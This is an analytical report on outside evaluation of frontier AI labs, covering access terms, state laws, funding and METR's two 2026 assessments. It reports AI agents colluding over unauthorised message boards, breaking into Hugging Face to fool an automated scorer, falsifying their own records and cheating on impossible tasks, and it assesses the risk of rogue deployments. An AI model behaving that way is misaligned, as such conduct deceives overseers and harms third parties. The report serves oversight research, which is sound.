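- The lab appoints one person to coordinate the evaluation, and both sides follow a common standard so that they do not have to negotiate every detail again.

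More advanced tools might eventually let evaluators run tests without seeing the underlying secrets, but these are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

Charnock and colleagues think level 2 is "clearly within reach" with existing safeguards. This seems reasonable, since labs have offered most of its parts at one time or another. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models and see token probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers details of their filters. The paper is less convincing when it argues that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks because labs already accept outside assessments voluntarily. Labs' behaviour suggests that they find their present arrangements worthwhile, but it is weak evidence of whether they would gain from more demanding ones.

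A lab may have security reasons to stop an evaluator from revealing how a filter works, but a broadly drafted confidentiality agreement could also stop the evaluator from revealing that the filter fails.

### Formal routes to access

#### Researcher programmes and protection for testers

The easiest way for outsiders to get access to models is through a lab's own researcher programme. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give outside researchers free credit for using their models. The credit makes research on public models cheaper, but ordinary participants do not get unreleased models or training records, and the lab decides who may take part.

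People who test public models without a lab's invitation risk having their accounts closed or being sued, because labs' terms of use forbid many things a tester has to try, such as getting a model to produce dangerous instructions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Since criminals could also claim to be researchers, the paper suggests that trusted bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies. These promises would make it safer to study public models, but would not give outsiders access to models a lab has not released.

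#### The European code

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code goes further than the researcher programmes because it covers models before release. Companies that sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. After release, evaluators must also be able to study the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought.

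The Code does not define appropriate access in technical terms. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to levels 1, 2 and 3. They read the Code as requiring at least level 1, but admit that others could read it differently and that following best practice may not always be enough to comply. Because the standard is based on current practice, labs have some control over what it requires. The standard would rise if they all offered evaluators more access, but no lab has an obvious reason to go first.

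#### New York

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and say in it how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by saying that no outsiders took part.

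The Act gives the state more information than it gives the public. Every three months, large developers must normally send a state office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Outsiders have had almost no regular source of information about this risk, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. Companies may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so it could miss a very capable model that a company trained more efficiently.

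New York State is also building its own expertise. Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York, on 10 November 2026. More than 80 scientists will take part from their home institutions, according to the local news report *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). They will evaluate the most advanced models and develop tools and standards for others to use. Hochul argued that too much was at stake for the state to rely on AI companies' assurances.

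Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre will also help the state office that enforces the RAISE Act to review companies' safety frameworks. This could be useful because the office may struggle to hire people who can tell a serious framework from a vague one. But the frameworks are public, so anyone can already criticise them. The Act's rules on transparency and reporting do not entitle the centre to test a model before release, so its scientists would probably need the lab's agreement, as METR does.

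#### Illinois

Illinois has come closest to requiring access by law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a law, signed by the governor in July 2026, that is the first in the United States to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, and the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that fails to arrange an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

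Auditors must get all the materials they need but must follow the company's security and confidentiality rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Officials may therefore find it as hard as the public does to tell whether a company has redacted too much.

The audit is also narrower than most safety research. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that auditors will check whether a company followed its own published framework. They will not judge how capable a model is or whether its safeguards are adequate. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that made specific promises. The centre calls the audit a modest requirement and thinks its success depends partly on companies publishing concrete frameworks.

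Under these laws, European evaluators can cite a minimum testing period, New York officials will receive confidential summaries, and, in Illinois, auditors hired by the labs will see internal records. But a university researcher with a good idea for testing an unreleased model still has to persuade the lab to grant access.

### What the new grants can buy

Independent groups have much more money than they had a few years ago. Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving is worth up to $160 million. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Redwood Research has a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from several funders,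 including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, but that money also has to pay for fellowships and events.

Governments have joined philanthropists in funding independent institutes. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero more than $200 million, which exceeds even Resolution's grant. New York's centre started with $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY (2026). Its scientists can also use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project that provides computing power for research in New York.

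These sums are large for nonprofits and universities, but AI research is becoming expensive even for people who do not train large models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A rough budget shows what it would cost an independent group to work in the same way. For 60 researchers working 250 days a year:

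60 × 250 × $2,400 = $36 million a year

Resolution's base grant would pay for three years of this, with nothing left for salaries, offices or its own experiments. Redwood's grant would last one year. Assuming, purely for illustration, that each researcher also cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would rise to $54 million a year. Resolution's base grant would then last two years, and the full $160 million would last about three.

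The estimate could be too low or too high. Total spending depends on the average per researcher, not the median, and a few very heavy users could push the average well above $2,400. OpenAI runs its own models and so doesn't pay list prices, but an outside group normally does unless a lab gives it free use, as labs do for METR. However, many researchers need far less AI than OpenAI's do. A group that used a tenth as much would spend $3.6 million a year, which Resolution could easily afford.

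Resolution probably cannot economise that much, because its plan relies on AI to speed up mathematical research. Most university groups have to, because a professor with five doctoral students would need $3 million a year to give them as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher uses, far more than an ordinary academic grant provides. The new money can give a few specialised groups working conditions similar to a lab's for several years, while most academics have to choose questions they can study cheaply.

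### Whether independent groups can hire

Resolution's grant suggests that staff may be harder to get than money. Coefficient Giving tied almost a third of it to a combination of hiring and computing needs. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally do, but it will not match the shares that frontier labs give their staff. For an experienced researcher at a fast-growing company, those shares may be worth more than the salary.

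Companies also hire most new AI specialists, leaving fewer for independent groups. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011, while 20% stayed in academia. These figures are several years old, and industry includes many companies that do not build frontier models. But they show that industry was hiring a growing share of new PhDs well before the latest increase in AI companies' revenue.

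The independent groups are still small. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI planned in January 2026 to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to support more than 20 fellows annually. UK AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, is unusually large. New York's centre has a similar number of affiliated scientists, but they will keep their posts at other institutions, so at first it will mostly connect people who already work in the state. Its interim directors, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, also hold senior jobs elsewhere. The centre plans to recruit nationally in fields including the mathematical limits of AI, formal verification and hardware security.

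Some researchers will accept lower pay because they want the freedom that independent groups offer or would rather not help build more powerful models. FAR.AI's fellowships could also increase the number of qualified people, but new fellows need time to train before they can lead the evaluation of a frontier model.

A shortage of experienced staff also limits what outsiders can do with the access they get. Three evaluators with 20 business days have 60 working days between them to learn how a model behaves, design tests, repeat the important ones and write up the results. If two labs release models in the same month, a small group may have to turn one down or do both evaluations badly. A law that gave every qualified evaluator level 3 access would not solve this, because evaluators need more time and expertise to use the extra information.

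## Two outside assessments made inside the labs in 2026

Twice in 2026, AI companies gave METR access that no law required and that ordinary researcher programmes do not offer. In the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their best internal models. In the summer, OpenAI let it examine the records of a serious security incident. METR published the main terms of both arrangements, so outsiders can see what the companies shared and what they kept under their own control.

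### The Frontier Risk Report

METR ran the first assessment as a pilot, and the four companies took part voluntarily. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents the companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results for 16 February to 16 March.

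Most outside evaluators test one model shortly before its release. METR instead assessed each company as a whole, at a time not tied to any release, and designed a process it could repeat. This suited the risk it was studying, which can arise even if a company never releases the model.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about the models' capabilities, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR also used published sources, its own tests of public models, and a separate exercise in which testers had looked for weaknesses from inside Anthropic. An Anthropic employee had started that collaboration, and METR's report was the first to publish some of its findings.

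#### Redactions and the silent exit

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments, but no company had the right to approve the final text. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, under which METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

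The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. Under what METR calls a silent exit, each company could leave at any time before it approved information for publication, and METR would not tell the public.

Because the private reports came first, a company could read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw. The four names on the public report therefore do not show how many companies started the process. Suppose ten companies took part over several rounds, and the two that had serious problems left after reading their private reports. The published reports would cover eight companies and describe no serious problems, even if METR had described all eight accurately.

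Being able to leave silently probably made companies easier to recruit for a process that none of them had tried before, because they could withdraw without embarrassment. But it also makes the results harder to interpret, because readers cannot tell whether the companies that stayed were the ones with the least to hide.

METR handled redactions more openly. In a redaction summary statement at the top of its report, it said that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed at a company's request, except where the report noted it.

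METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. The companies also removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those removals. A statement that mentions no redactions therefore means that METR did not think they hid anything that would change its conclusions, but readers may still see less support for those conclusions than METR did.

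The companies paid METR nothing, but they did supply the models and the staff time, without which it could not have done the work.

#### What METR found

METR considered whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against a company's security and monitoring. METR expected the situation to worsen within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. According to The Decoder, the report also documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies.

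This finding was uncomfortable for the industry, and METR was able to publish it even though the companies had the power to redact. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities, so readers could hardly tell which company had the worst problem. The report was therefore of little help to customers or job applicants who wanted to reward the most careful company. Naming the weakest company, though, might have made it less willing to take part again.

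#### METR's admission about relationships

METR acknowledged that it depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected some of its judgements and the design of the pilot, for example the silent exit. It also said it had set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment.

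METR said it left out some claims partly because it needed good relations. Careful researchers also often leave out claims that are weak or irrelevant, so readers cannot tell whether METR would have published the omitted claims about a company whose cooperation it did not need.

One commenter on METR's post thought this admission might be the most important part of the report, and wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR had already conceded much of this, writing that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It stood by its conclusions and pointed out that the companies had given it more access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had received before. For future assessments, it wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

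### The Hugging Face investigation

The second case began when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents might be responsible, and told the public the next day. METR published its proposal for independent investigations of such incidents on 28 July, and agreed with OpenAI the next day to carry one out.

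OpenAI asked for the investigation, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). It was not required to do so. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, a Platformer article whose author has a fiancé at Anthropic, called the safety changes OpenAI later announced the least it could do, but credited the company for opening its records voluntarily.

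Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the assessment with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI.

#### The questions OpenAI allowed

The terms are set out in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

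1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only being tested?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked the investigators to include the last question. The question was reasonable, although OpenAI stood to benefit if the answer put some of the blame on the test. The investigators found that the test had contributed. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be attacked in the way the instructions require, and agents given impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat.

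OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team saw were from 7 July onwards. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the team could not investigate either of these.

The agreement left out the most ambitious parts of METR's July proposal, including the causes of the agents' behavior in training and the planned fix. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The outside assessors could establish much of what the agents had done, but not why OpenAI had failed to prevent it.

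#### How the team tested OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The team started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. It asked for more and received about 200, but it didn't get the full contents of the agents' message board until late on the last day. The team wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how complete the data were.

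OpenAI invited the three back on 5 and 6 August. This time they tested whether they had the right transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, 15 of which were about the attack, and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the team's transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

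The original transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, so there is no need to suspect OpenAI of hiding the rest. But the investigators could not have known how much was missing without checking. They reported the gap in their second draft and proposed a better way to collect the data. OpenAI then collected a much larger set, using a simple search like the one they had suggested, and invited them back again on 15 and 16 August.

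Wijk and colleagues now had about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, they matched 93 to the exact action that had produced each one and traced another six to an agent in the set. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The last visit changed the findings as well as the team's confidence in them. The investigators discovered only during that visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, their report would have lacked one of its most important findings.

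OpenAI had earlier turned down a request for broader data because collecting it would take too long. The team had agreed to go ahead without the data, provided it could clearly describe the resulting limits. The team's freedom to tell readers what was missing may have given OpenAI a reason to supply more data.

#### What the team could not check

The investigators could not use the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after a security incident, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would behave in different circumstances. They also had to request records from OpenAI rather than search its systems themselves, although they spoke at some length with nine of the company's researchers.

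Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. In one case it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept an agent's own view of what it was doing, which could make bad behaviour look more innocent.

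Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They said that without AI the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available. A longer investigation could have included more human reading.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. That is about $22,000 a day for each investigator, roughly nine times the figure OpenAI later reported for its median researcher. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. This help was generous and useful, but an evaluator that needs this much computing power for an investigation depends on the company to keep providing it.

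#### Who could change the report

OpenAI promised at the start that the team could publish the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Almost all the evidence was non-public, so OpenAI could in principle have removed most of the report. Readers would still have known that an investigation had taken place and roughly what it covered.

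OpenAI allowed many embarrassing details to appear in the report. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the team marked the passages it had to paraphrase instead. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. Where OpenAI and the team could agree on wording, the report describes what is missing. According to the redaction summary statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

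The company's influence went beyond redaction. It commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone as well as correcting errors. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Readers cannot see the effect of such decisions from a redaction summary statement, because softened wording leaves no visible mark in the text.

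### What the outside report added

The investigators and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how to fool the test's automated scoring system, and some also worked on falsifying records of their actions.

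The outsiders' most valuable contribution was probably their finding about the agents' motive. OpenAI described the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test, and wrote that the agents had inferred Hugging Face might hold solutions. But the investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of making contact with each other, and that they attacked mainly because they thought the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. A company that thought its agents only wanted the answers might respond by hiding the answers better, which would do little about agents that were trying to deceive the system that checked them.

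In the cases the investigators saw, agents that explained why they wanted to alter their records were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people. A human investigator might still have relied on the same records.

OpenAI's report was shorter than the investigators' (37 pages to 91), but it covered a longer period and included facts that the outsiders had no permission to investigate. On 27 June, for example, security staff traced suspicious activity to the same type of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some changes and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before agents set up the main message board. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

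OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. This could help explain the behaviour, but the investigators could not pursue it because causes in training were outside their scope.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), published on Don't Worry About the Vase, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's account. He thought OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew and had shown little self-reflection about its decisions, safety culture or approach to alignment. Forlini noticed that OpenAI had also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents and all of the agents' messages, although its staff had shown some of those messages at a conference earlier that month.

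The outside report could not make up for OpenAI's silence about its own decisions, because the investigators were not permitted to assess how the company handled the incident. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings, but a company's paid adviser is in a different position from an investigator who publishes a separate account.

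The comparison may also understate what the outsiders contributed. OpenAI received their first draft on 1 August and several revisions later, and it says their work informed its own analysis. Some of their findings may therefore appear in OpenAI's report as well as their own.

### Whether these terms allow independence

Some readers of the Hugging Face report argued online that the terms of the investigation ruled out real independence. OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite METR or Redwood back if it disliked the result. Critics thought OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an independent investigation without undergoing one. Some wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and a law to compel companies that would not agree.

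Other critics thought that three people were too few, and that it made little sense to study a week of the agents' activity without the preceding months. One suggested that the team should have withdrawn publicly once it realised how much of the background was off limits.

The investigators had disclosed most of these limitations themselves. They stood by their conclusions, stressed that OpenAI had been forthcoming when they asked for more data, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. If they had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' motives.

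OpenAI had most of the power, as critics say, but the investigators had some independence. They showed that OpenAI's first selection of evidence was badly incomplete, obtained a better one, and published conclusions that made the incident look worse. OpenAI's control over the questions probably protected it more than its control over the text. Its redactions removed details from the answers, but the agreed scope kept the investigators from assessing the company's own conduct at all.

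The precedent is excellent in giving outsiders repeated visits, a large body of unredacted transcripts and the freedom to publish the terms, but poor in letting OpenAI choose the dates and exclude its own decisions from the assessment. If other companies copied all of these arrangements, outsiders could keep producing detailed accounts of what AI agents did without ever examining the people in charge of them.

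| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| How it began | METR ran a pilot; four companies volunteered | OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research |
| Period | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 26 June to 13 July 2026, but almost all the data were from 7 July onwards |
| Who set the scope | METR, which worked out the process with company staff | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on seven questions |
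| Access to models | Each company's most capable internal models | No access to the main model; free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis |
| Other evidence | Non-public information on capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' message board and conversations with nine researchers |
| Company control of the text | No right of approval; companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information | OpenAI could redact non-public information other than the general scope and terms |
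| Silent exit | Yes, until a company approved information for publication | Not among the published terms |
| Redaction summary statement | Nothing important removed except where noted | Nothing important removed except where noted |
| Payment | None, under METR's usual policy | None, but about $400,000 of free model use |
| Admitted effect of relationships | On the silent exit, objections to redactions and some unflattering claims | On some decisions about drafting, editing and redactions |

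## Whether money and permission change what researchers find

METR says its need for good relations with AI companies affected some of its decisions about what to publish. Nobody has measured how large such effects are in AI safety research, but researchers in other fields have measured what happens when a company pays, chooses or supervises the people who study it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

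The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although the work cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

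The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
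- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

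Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made almost all the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

Because the changes came as a package, Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also thought the changes depended on each other. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing the job better, and checks would do little if lenient auditors still got more business.

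Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. These rules failed to prevent cheating while factories chose and paid their auditors. Illinois could have the same problem, because its new law lets AI companies hire their own auditors.

AI differs from factory pollution in ways that limit the comparison. Engineers can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same gases. A second team can repeat some tests on an AI model, but it has no instrument that measures how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, far more than the number of organisations that can evaluate a frontier model. METR also publishes its reviews, so other experts can criticise them, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported only to the factory and the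 regulator.

### Industry-funded drug trials

Research on drug trials covers many more studies, but it compares existing trials instead of assigning funders at random. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined the results of 75 papers. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

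Studies sponsored by a drug's or device's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the evidence for this was weaker.

Companies may prefer to pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work, which could explain part of the gap without any bias. That preference does less to explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often, which the review also found.

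The usual checks on a study's methods did not reveal the cause. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that these checks miss some kind of industry bias.

Sharing the cost with another funder may make results less likely to favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded with others. Companies may keep their most promising drugs for trials they control, so shared funding may not explain the whole difference.

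The findings on methods matter most for AI. A lab could commission a careful test of a danger its model does not pose, and a reviewer who checked only the methods would find nothing wrong. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI influenced the outcome mainly by limiting the questions, and checking the investigators' methods would not have revealed this.

The direction of any bias is harder to predict in AI than in drug research. A drug company wants its product to look effective and safe, but an AI lab may also benefit from evidence that its model is extremely powerful, even if that evidence makes the model look more dangerous.

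### Meta's election studies

In 2020, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began working with outside academics to study how its platforms affected that year's American election. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money for themselves. When journals published the first four papers three years later, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stated that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

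Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's official observer. Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings, read drafts and internal documents, and conducted 41 interviews. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said the academics had independence "by permission from Meta". Wagner called the work trustworthy but did not think other collaborations should copy the arrangement.

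The academics had the final word on how to design the studies, analyse the data and present the findings. Meta could refuse a request on legal or privacy grounds, and it did not let them invent new features to test. They could show people posts in chronological order, for instance, but could not test a new kind of feed that might reduce polarisation. They also could not analyse the raw data on their own computers.

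Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. One team of academics wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta told them they could not have it. After a journal accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have had some network data. Wagner could not tell whether the earlier refusal was evasion or a misunderstanding.

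Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. They had good reasons, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. But it meant the first headlines largely cleared Facebook of blame, while a broader study of the information people saw on the platform had to wait. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, then presented the four papers as further evidence that the company's platforms do little harm on their own. Wagner and staff at the journal *Science* thought Clegg had gone too far.

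This case applies to AI more directly than the others, because AI companies also control data that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. In Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, for example, the company collected the data for them. The main lesson is that outsiders need to know what records exist before they can ask for the right ones. The Hugging Face investigators learned how much was missing only by tracing randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and the Meta academics had no comparable test. Anthropic has since given METR access like an employee's, which should help because outsiders can then see for themselves what records exist.

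Refusing payment protected the academics from one kind of pressure. But Wagner pointed out that they could afford to refuse it because their universities had money for research assistants and a public relations firm. Researchers in poorer countries often lack that kind of funding.

#### Social media research as a whole

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for similar ties across the field. They examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and checked whether any author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but one was apparent from the paper itself for only 20%. Among the papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered.

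Some of the editors had recent industry links too. They handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and the published papers never mentioned these links.

Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This fits the worry that industry draws attention towards users' choices and away from the design of its products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not show that industry money caused the pattern, and they defined ties broadly: having written a paper with a Microsoft employee counted as a tie, even on a later paper about Facebook. The study is strong evidence that authors disclose too little, but weaker evidence that their ties changed what they studied. It did not test whether individual findings were wrong.

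### Funding ties in AI papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums because they exclude unacknowledged funding and papers by company staff who named no funder.

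Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite each other. The extra attention may still be deserved, because companies could be good at picking strong researchers or have the computing power to run better experiments.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined authors' employers across 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28% of the papers had at least one author with an industry affiliation, and in 2024 more than one in three did. The field's main professional association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences, though the same people had to declare them when they published in journals.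 Bosten and Kleinberg suggested adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission form.

Neither paper tested whether funded researchers reach conclusions that suit their funders. That is easier to test in medicine, where different sponsors often pay for trials of the same kind of drug. In AI, researchers could compare how funded and unfunded teams judged the same model, but few models have had several full outside evaluations. The counts show that industry ties are common and disclosure is patchy, but the case that these ties distort AI findings still rests mainly on evidence from other fields.

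### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to measure AI progress. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI said its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

One of Epoch's contractors complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the people who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, according to The Decoder. Many thought only Epoch would use their work.

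Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of OpenAI's funding. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as an independent check. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

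Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He admitted that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors about the funding. Epoch later said that the contract had only prevented it from naming the company, and that it could have told contributors an AI company was paying. The secrecy OpenAI imposed therefore explains part of what went wrong, and Epoch's poor communication explains the rest.

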